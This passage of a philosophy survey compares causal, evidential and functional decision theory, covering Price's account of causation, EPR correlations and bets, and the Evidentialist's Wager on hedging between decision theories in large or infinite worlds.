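If Gibbard and Harper's formula contains only counterfactuals, a critic can ask why "if I stayed silent, my clone would stay silent" should not be one of them. If it were included, Twinky would follow the formula exactly by staying silent.

Schwarz made a related point about FDT. In much of their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to claim that an agent who took one box would get a million, and that CDT wrongly denies this. If that were the only disagreement, FDT would be a special case of CDT as Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Sobel and Joyce conceived it, with an unusual view about which counterfactuals are true.

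Schwarz gives several reasons why FDT is not such a special case. If an agent can see that the right-hand box is empty and someone asks what she would get by taking only that box, the natural answer in English is an empty box. How well one-boxers do in the long run doesn't affect whether that answer is true. He allows that a backtracking reading becomes available when the predictor is very reliable, but the ordinary reading remains available too. FDT also scores some acts by considering situations in which the agent never performs them. It favours refusing blackmail because a refuser would probably receive no threat, and without a threat there is nothing to refuse. A counterfactual about refusing could not lead to a situation in which she doesn't refuse, because "if she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true. Finally, FDT officially supposes that a function has a certain output, not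 that the agent performs a certain act. Schwarz advises Yudkowsky and Soares to rely only on that supposition and to drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

The appeal to English is less decisive than the other reasons, because Skyrms stipulated his counterfactuals and a critic of CDT can do the same. The point about blackmail does not apply to exact copies, since Twinky performs the act under each supposition. So a counterfactual theory distinct from FDT could hold the match between copies fixed. It would recommend that Twinky stay silent without recommending that anyone refuse a threat they have already received.

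Lewis's definition of causal dependence requires only that two events be distinct and that one would have been more likely if the other had happened. Twinky's silence and her clone's are distinct events, so if the counterfactual about the clone were true in the relevant sense, the clone's silence would causally depend on hers, and CDT itself would recommend silence. Gallow takes a similar view of determinism. He says that if he were persuaded that the laws vary with an agent's choice in this sense, he would be persuaded that she influences them. The formula therefore leaves open whether logical dependence counts. Causal theorists exclude it by holding the clone's choice fixed, and they have to defend that decision directly.

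### Causation from the agent's point of view

The philosopher Huw Price gives up that decision but keeps the word "causation". *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (Price 2011) starts from Lewis's Principal Principle, that a person who knows the chance of an event should normally have a degree of confidence in it equal to that chance. Lewis made an exception for anyone with a crystal ball or other direct evidence about how a chance process will turn out.

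Suppose that God offers an agent a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 if she correctly bets on heads and $50 if she correctly bets on tails. Satan, who is also truthful, then tells her that on the occasions when she bets, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time. The two ways of scoring the bets are

| | Using the chances | Using Satan's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on heads | 0.5 × $100 = $50 | 0.01 × $100 = $1 |
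| Bets on tails | 0.5 × $50 = $25 | 0.99 × $50 = $49.50 |

Under Lewis's own exception, she should follow the evidence and bet on tails. Now suppose that she may also decline to bet. She then knows from Satan only how the coin is likely to land *if* she bets, and CDT does not use probabilities conditional on an act. If the states are heads and tails, the only unconditional probability available is one half, so CDT recommends heads. But it would be odd if being allowed to refuse a free bet, an option she would never take, changed which bet was best.

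Lewis's official version makes the conflict less clear, because its dependency hypotheses would state only that the coin is fair. Applying CDT then requires the value of betting on tails with a fair coin, and it is unclear whether to calculate this from the chance or from Satan's evidence. Lewis knew that foreknowledge of chance events was a difficulty, but he set such cases aside and said he had no firm views about them.

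A causal theorist can accept betting on tails without giving up two-boxing. Someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads, whereas a one-boxer who finds the million would have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Price therefore describes a version in which the coin, tossed at midnight, determines whether the opaque box will contain a million. Satan reveals that tails, which fills the box, comes up in 99% of the cases where people take one box, and heads in 99% of the cases where they take both. The causal theorist can still take both boxes, but she has to state her theory so that it uses the evidence about the coin in the simple bet but not in this one. Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that cases like these raise no new problem for CDT, and that some of them are really problems for theories of supposition.

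Price prefers to change the account of causation. Ned Hall had proposed treating chance as an expert on what to believe given one's evidence, so if Satan's information is good, the chances are not what they seemed. Price similarly treats causation as an expert on what follows from acting. On his proposal, B causally depends on A if an ideally informed and rational deliberator would regard her doing A as changing the probability of B. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box makes the million more likely from the chooser's standpoint, so her choice influences the prediction, and CDT recommends taking only that box. On the same account, Twinky's silence would influence her clone's.

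On Price's account, smoking does not count as a cause of the lesion. He appeals to the tickle defence, on which smoking gives a clear-headed agent no further evidence that she has the gene. He also proposes randomly assigning people to follow EDT or CDT and seeing who does better. People who abstained because they were assigned EDT would have the gene as often as anyone else, so following EDT would gain them nothing. If followers of EDT still ended up richer in Newcomb's problem, Price would conclude that the dependence on their choice is real. A causal theorist can reply, as she does to Sjölander's measure, that an assignment made before the prediction may influence the predictor in the ordinary causal way.

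### Does causal decision theory keep any content of its own?

An obvious objection is that Price has only renamed evidential dependence. In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations*, Ahmed and Caulton (2014) observe that on his view it is hard to see how EDT and CDT could ever disagree, or why anyone would then want a distinctively causal theory. Price anticipates this objection and replies that causal concepts are still useful because they package evidence in a form that people can apply without difficult probabilistic reasoning, much as programmers prefer a high-level language to machine code. He also lets his opponents keep their own concept of causation, provided they accept that CDT then gives the wrong advice in strange cases. Either way, he thinks it is rational to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

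Price then asks his opponents why causation in their sense should guide action at all. He imagines someone who insists on betting on heads because the chances are even, whatever Satan has revealed. This person explains his losses by saying that the rewards were reserved for the irrational. Few people would find this convincing, and Price thinks two-boxers are in the same position.

Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, turn this into a dilemma, using an example from Michael Dummett. A man notices that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it does not contain a bill. He keeps this up for several months, investigates, and finds no ordinary explanation. Saying the word costs him tuppence, so he saves tuppence by keeping quiet, whatever is already in the envelope. Yet Dummett thought it would be rational to say it. A causal theorist could insist that causes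 never come after their effects, but she would then have to explain why rational choice should always respect that rule. She could instead define causation as whatever makes such acts rational, but then she cannot tell whether the word influences the envelope's contents until she knows whether it is rational to say it, so CDT gives her no guidance in the cases where people disagree.

The dilemma exposes a gap in the standard defence of two-boxing. That defence relies on counterfactuals that hold the contents fixed, and critics are asking why those counterfactuals matter. But much of the appeal of Dummett's example comes from leaving the success of saying "Click!" unexplained. After months of perfect success, a sensible person might suspect that saying it influences the post, and CDT recommends saying it if that suspicion is strong enough. CDT and EDT conflict only if he is nearly certain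 that it has no influence. Price's view also has a drawback for anyone hoping to defend CDT, because it keeps the theory's name but accepts EDT's advice in the disputed cases.

### Entangled particles

Ahmed and Caulton take a test case from physics that involves neither Satan nor a predictor. They consider experiments on entangled particles, known as EPR experiments after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. A source sends one particle of each pair to each of two receivers. Each receiver has a switch with three settings and displays "y" or "n". According to Schwarz's summary of the results, the receivers always display the same reading when their switches are on the same setting, but only a quarter of the time when the settings differ.

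Ahmed and Caulton distinguish eight hypotheses about what explains these results, and argue that three of them set CDT against the observed statistics. On one of the three, there is no causal influence in either direction between anything at one receiver and anything at the other, and no common cause. Suppose both switches are on setting 3, and let x and y be the chances of "y" at the two receivers. If the readings are causally independent, Ahmed has CDT treat the chance that they agree as

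xy + (1 − x)(1 − y),

which is one half when both chances are one half. CDT would then value a bet that pays $1 if the readings agree at only $0.50. It would advise an agent to refuse the bet at a price of $0.90, although she knows that the readings always agree and that she would gain $0.10.

The formula equals 1 only when both chances are 0 or both are 1. If that holds for all three settings, each pair in effect carries a fixed list of readings, such as "y, y, n". This leads to the hypothesis that a prior state of the particles fixes the readings and that the choice of settings does not influence that state. Since each of the three readings is either "y" or "n", at least two must be the same, so at least one of the combinations 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3 would produce a match. If an agent holds her opinion about the list fixed while she compares settings, as CDT requires, her probabilities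 of a match for the three combinations add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is a third or more.

Suppose someone offers her a choice of three bets for $0.30 each. In each, she sets the switches to one of these combinations and wins $1 if the readings match. CDT gives at least one bet a value of $0.33 or more, so it recommends buying one. But whichever she buys, she will win only a quarter of the time and lose an average of $0.05. EDT uses the observed frequency and recommends refusing. Her choice of settings must be correlated with a list that the particles already carry and that she does not influence, so the particles resemble Newcomb's predictor.

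CDT avoids the conflict if the settings at one receiver influence the other faster than light, or if they influence the earlier state of the particles backwards in time. Ahmed and Caulton concede that the conflict also does not arise on any version of the many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe. A causal theorist could adopt one of these views, but it would be strange to choose an interpretation of physics to protect a theory of choice. They also argue that she faces a problem if she gives any of the three hypotheses any credence. Suppose, for example, that she gives a probability of 1% to the hypothesis on which CDT values the first bet at $0.50, and is otherwise sure that the receivers will agree. She will then value the bet at 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $0.50 = $0.995, and refuse to buy it for $0.998, although she knows she would win.

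Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper (2017), in *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, reply that these experiments are not Newcomb problems and that, on any interpretation, CDT handles them as well as EDT does. In their view, a causal theorist should take account of every lawlike correlation, including entanglement correlations that may not be causal.

This is a good reply to the bet on agreement at the same setting, where the correlation is between two readings, neither of which is the agent's act. She can say that if she set both switches to 3, the chance of agreement would be 1, and Lewis's theory does not require her to calculate that chance by multiplying two separate chances. As with the photons and the filter, her act's effect on a pair need not be the sum of its effects on each member. Ahmed and Caulton had already argued that CDT is about what a setting tends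 to bring about on a single occasion, and that such chances may differ from long-run frequencies. But quantum mechanics assigns a probability of 1 to agreement, and a defender can reasonably take that to be the chance on each occasion.

The reply is much weaker if the particles carry a fixed list, because the agent's choice of settings is then correlated with an earlier state of the world. If CDT may count that correlation because it is lawlike, it should also count the correlations between Twinky and her exact copy, and between a chooser and a predictor who calculates from the laws of nature. A causal theorist who refuses to count the correlation with the earlier state has to recommend a losing bet, unless she can rule out the fixed-list hypothesis on physical grounds.

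## Large worlds with many similar agents

Few causal theorists are completely certain that CDT is right. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue that even a small doubt should often lead them to act as EDT recommends, if they care about other people and think the universe contains many agents like themselves.

Their main example is a Newcomb problem with medicine instead of money, in which the agent wants to save as many lives as possible. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected the agent to take only Box B, and is otherwise empty.

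| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes box B only | 10 lives | 0 lives |
| Takes both boxes | 11 lives | 1 life |

CDT recommends taking both boxes, which saves one more life whatever box B contains. If the predictor is 99% accurate, EDT values taking one box at 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives and taking both at 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives, so it favours taking one box by 8.8 lives.

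Suppose she has 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT. If she weights what is at stake under each theory by her credence in it, EDT's 8.8 lives count for 0.088 and CDT's one life counts for 0.99, so she should take both boxes. Now suppose other agents elsewhere face the same problem and decide as she does. Under EDT, her taking one box is evidence that they all do, and that each saves 8.8 more lives on average. Under CDT, the other agents don't change what is at stake in her choice, because she cannot influence them.

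In general, let c be her credence in EDT. Let d be the amount by which CDT favours one act, and e the amount by which EDT favours the other for each of N similar agents, including her. Hedging between the theories favours EDT's act when

cNe > (1 − c)d.

If c is 1% and d equals e, N must be above 99. In the medical case, e is 8.8 times d, so N need only be above 11.25, and twelve agents are enough. The other agents don't have to be exact copies like Twinky's clone. If her taking one box makes each of M others only one percentage point more likely to do the same, the condition becomes

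0.01 × 8.8 × (1 + 0.01M) > 0.99,

which holds when M is above 1,025.

The argument works only if she cares about people she will never meet. Someone who plays the ordinary Newcomb problem for her own benefit gains nothing when strangers find a million dollars, so for her N is always 1.

### Reasons to hedge

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, had already proposed that agents should account for their uncertainty about decision theory. At the time, he thought this produced strong new arguments for CDT.

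In one case that supports hedging, box A is visibly empty, and box B contains $1,000,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expected the agent to take only B. Under CDT, it doesn't matter whether she also takes the empty box. Under EDT, taking it lowers her expected payoff by $980,000. So even if she is 90% confident of CDT, she seems to have good reason to leave the empty box. A causal theorist can leave it without hedging, since CDT permits either choice, but CDT does not explain why she *should* leave it.

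A causal theorist will find it harder to avoid hedging if the visible box contains a stick of gum and the other box may contain a million doses of the cure. CDT then recommends taking both boxes to gain the gum. Most people would find this reckless in anyone with even slight sympathy for EDT.

MacAskill and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which the visible box contains a million doses, and the opaque one contains another million and some gum if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. They think she should take both boxes because only the gum is now at stake under EDT. However, with a 99% accurate predictor, taking one box saves 990,000 lives on average and taking both saves 1,010,000, so EDT also recommends taking both. The example supports hedging only if the predictor is practically perfect. They report an experiment in which people were more likely to take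 one box when more was at stake under EDT, but people who simply followed EDT and doubted the predictor might have done the same.

Their other example is a book from the future that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5, and the agent will forget it after choosing. Neither theory recommends buying it, because CDT favours immediately taking both boxes and EDT favours immediately taking one. Yet refusing to spend $5 seems irresponsible when up to ten lives are at stake.

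### Comparing the stakes

Hedging between EDT and CDT requires a common unit. People who hedge between moral theories often lack one, because it is unclear how to compare, say, the wrongness of a lie in Kantian ethics with an amount of pleasure in utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues think decision theories are easier to compare because EDT and CDT disagree only about which probabilities to use, so a life saved has the same value under both.

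A critic might suspect that this scale favours EDT unfairly. A similar worry arises when someone hedges between total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's welfare, and average utilitarianism. If she makes the two theories' stakes equal in a world with one person, the stakes under total utilitarianism will be a billion times larger in a world with a billion people, so it will nearly always determine what she should do.

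MacAskill and colleagues answer that, on their scale, similar agents can also reduce EDT's stakes. Suppose an agent will donate whatever she finds to a good charity. Box A contains $10,000, and box B contains $20,000 if a 99% accurate predictor expected her to take only that box. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half as much money, always makes the same choice as she does, and gives his money to an organisation that undoes the charity's work. CDT favours taking both boxes by $10,000 with or without the twin. EDT favours taking only box B by $9,600 without the twin, but by only $4,800 with him.

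So EDT's advantage in the original case comes from beliefs about the world, not from the scale. But MacAskill and colleagues think cases like the evil twin are rare, so a causal theorist who hedges will hardly ever follow CDT when the theories conflict. She could avoid this by giving equally credible theories equal influence over each decision, regardless of the stakes. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects to this method in ethics because it ignores differences in stakes. It would have the same drawback here, since someone 51% confident in CDT would take the gum.

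### How many agents choose alike?

MacAskill and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ more people could live on Earth, and far more if humans settle space. Few of them would face a Newcomb problem, but even one in a trillion would be 10,000 people, about ten times as many as the argument needs.

The assumption of one percentage point is more doubtful. The more someone knows about how other people choose, the less she learns about them from her own choice. Suppose she starts with no idea what proportion of people take one box, has seen n people choose, and regards herself as a typical further case. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such estimates, her choice changes the probability that another person takes one box by 1/(n + 3). This is one percentage point if she has seen 97 people choose. If she has seen a million, the change is about a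 millionth, and she needs more than ten million similar agents instead of 1,025. That is a tiny fraction of 10¹⁶ but far more than the 10,000 people above, so whether the argument succeeds depends on numbers that nobody knows.

Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what she does. MacAskill and colleagues think she should expect these agents to be a minority unless she has reason to think she is unusual. If they were the majority, EDT itself would recommend taking both boxes, and the argument would then support taking both even for someone almost certain that one should take one box when nobody else is involved. They say it would be a striking coincidence if the agents who act as she does and those who do the opposite exactly cancelled out, and they make a similar point about good and evil twins.

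However, the stakes depend on the numbers she expects, which can cancel out even if the actual numbers do not. Suppose she thinks good twins are equally likely to outnumber evil ones by a billion or to be outnumbered by a billion. Her expected surplus of good twins is then zero, and she has only her own boxes to consider. If she instead gives the first possibility a probability of 51%, the expected surplus is 0.51 × 1 billion − 0.49 × 1 billion = 20 million, which is more than enough. So she needs only a weak reason to expect more good twins. She does know of one agent, herself, who combines her values with her way of making decisions.

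Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that if agents in distant civilisations reason alike but value different things, an agent who takes account of the others' values thereby gains evidence that they take account of hers. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that this argument can guide human decisions. He sketches a model in which agents are much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who do not. If he is right, there is less reason to cooperate with distant agents who have different values, but the argument for hedging becomes stronger, because an agent's choice would be little evidence of what her evil twins choose.

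### Very small credences

With enough similar agents, even a tiny credence in EDT can determine what someone should do. If 10¹⁶ people faced the medical problem and that person's choice changed each one's probability of taking one box by one percentage point, a credence in EDT of little more than one in a quadrillion would be enough. This resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for someone's wallet, and the victim has to agree because she cannot completely rule out that he is telling the truth. Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it lets tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate like this. Baker argues that the most prominent method of hedging between moral theories is fanatical, and the same calculation applies here.

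She could limit how much any outcome can matter. If nothing can matter more than fifty times as much as saving one life, a 1% credence in EDT contributes at most 0.5, compared with CDT's 0.99, so she should take both boxes. But she would then have to be almost indifferent between saving a few thousand people and saving billions. Baker adds that someone unsure whether such a limit is correct faces the original problem again, because much more is at stake if there is no limit. Wilkinson (2020) argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that avoiding fanaticism also has severe drawbacks, such as making the ranking of options depend on remote events that the options do not affect, including some in ancient Egypt.

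She might instead be averse to risk. *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that, given plausible assumptions about the world, EDT implies that agents should be risk-neutral in moral decisions. But this does not imply that she should be neutral about the risk that EDT itself is false. Similar agents' gains and losses may average out over many independent gambles, but if EDT is false, all of them are wrong to rely on it.

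The worry about tiny credences matters much less for someone with ordinary doubts about CDT. If her credence in EDT is 10%, N has to be above 0.9 / (0.1 × 8.8), or about 1.02, so one other agent who chooses as she does is enough. A credence of 10% is not high, given that almost a third of the philosophers in the 2020 survey favoured taking one box.

### Infinite worlds

Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe is infinite, in which case it may contain infinitely many exact copies of any agent. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith imagines someone choosing between a $5,000 donation that would save a life and a holiday with his family. Under EDT, his donation counts as infinitely many lives saved and infinitely many holidays lost.

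If there were infinitely many similar agents, hedging between CDT and EDT would favour taking both boxes, by the standard arithmetic of infinite numbers. On that arithmetic, infinitely many agents who save ten lives each save no more people in total than infinitely many who save one each. EDT would then rank the acts equally, and only CDT would favour one over the other.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result by comparing larger and larger regions of space and time centred on the agent. They count one act as better than another if its expected value is higher in every region beyond a certain size. In a region with N perfectly correlated agents, the stake is 8.8N lives under EDT and one life under CDT. Since EDT's stake grows without limit as N increases, any credence in EDT above zero is enough for its preferred act to win in a large enough region, and the exact comparison between the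 two theories' units no longer matters.

This method has a serious drawback, which is that it makes value depend on where people are. If everyone whom similar agents save is moved far away, and everyone whom dissimilar agents save is moved closer, the ranking of the two acts can reverse even though nobody is better or worse off. That violates the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person is equally well off in both. Amanda Askell has shown that if we accept this principle and some other plausible assumptions, many infinite worlds can't be compared. MacAskill and colleagues therefore claim only that people who want to avoid widespread incomparability will probably have to accept their conclusion. The Pareto principle is also open to dispute, since Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, find that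 it conflicts with the principle that one option is better than another if it is sure to turn out better.

CDT may face these problems too. In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) says that most human actions plausibly have infinitely many good and bad effects. If so, a causal theorist cannot simply add up the effects of taking both boxes and say that one life is at stake.

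### Must a causal theorist hedge?

Someone who gives EDT a credence of exactly zero has nothing to hedge against, but such certainty is hard to justify when so many well-informed people disagree. A causal theorist with some doubts can still refuse to hedge. On a view called My Favourite Theory, she should follow the theory she finds most credible. On a view that Baker calls hard externalism, she should act on the true decision theory even if she is unsure which one it is, so if CDT is true, she should take both boxes. This position is coherent, but it implies that she should take the gum and should not buy the $5 book.

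In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney defends hedging between moral theories by arguing that what is rational for an agent depends on her beliefs about what is worth choosing. This defence may not extend to decision theories, because they are themselves theories of what is rational. MacAskill and colleagues admit that they have no settled account of the "ought" in "an agent ought to hedge". They also face a regress, because anyone who is unsure about decision theories should presumably also be unsure how to hedge between them, and how to handle that further uncertainty. They assume the regress can be solved, but leave open whether people should hedge at all.

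Even if causal theorists should take one box as a precaution, CDT could still be the correct theory of rational choice. A doctor may treat a patient for a dangerous disease he probably doesn't have, and her decision to treat him is no evidence that he has it. Similarly, a causal theorist can take this precaution while believing that EDT is false.

The argument would also favour EDT's advice in cases where that advice seems wrong. In the smoking lesion example, EDT favoured abstaining by 5 and CDT favoured smoking by 1. Suppose someone has a credence of 1% in EDT and cares about other smokers as much as herself. By this argument, she should abstain if at least 20 people, including her, are in the same position and would choose alike, even though she is certain that abstaining cannot prevent any cases of cancer.
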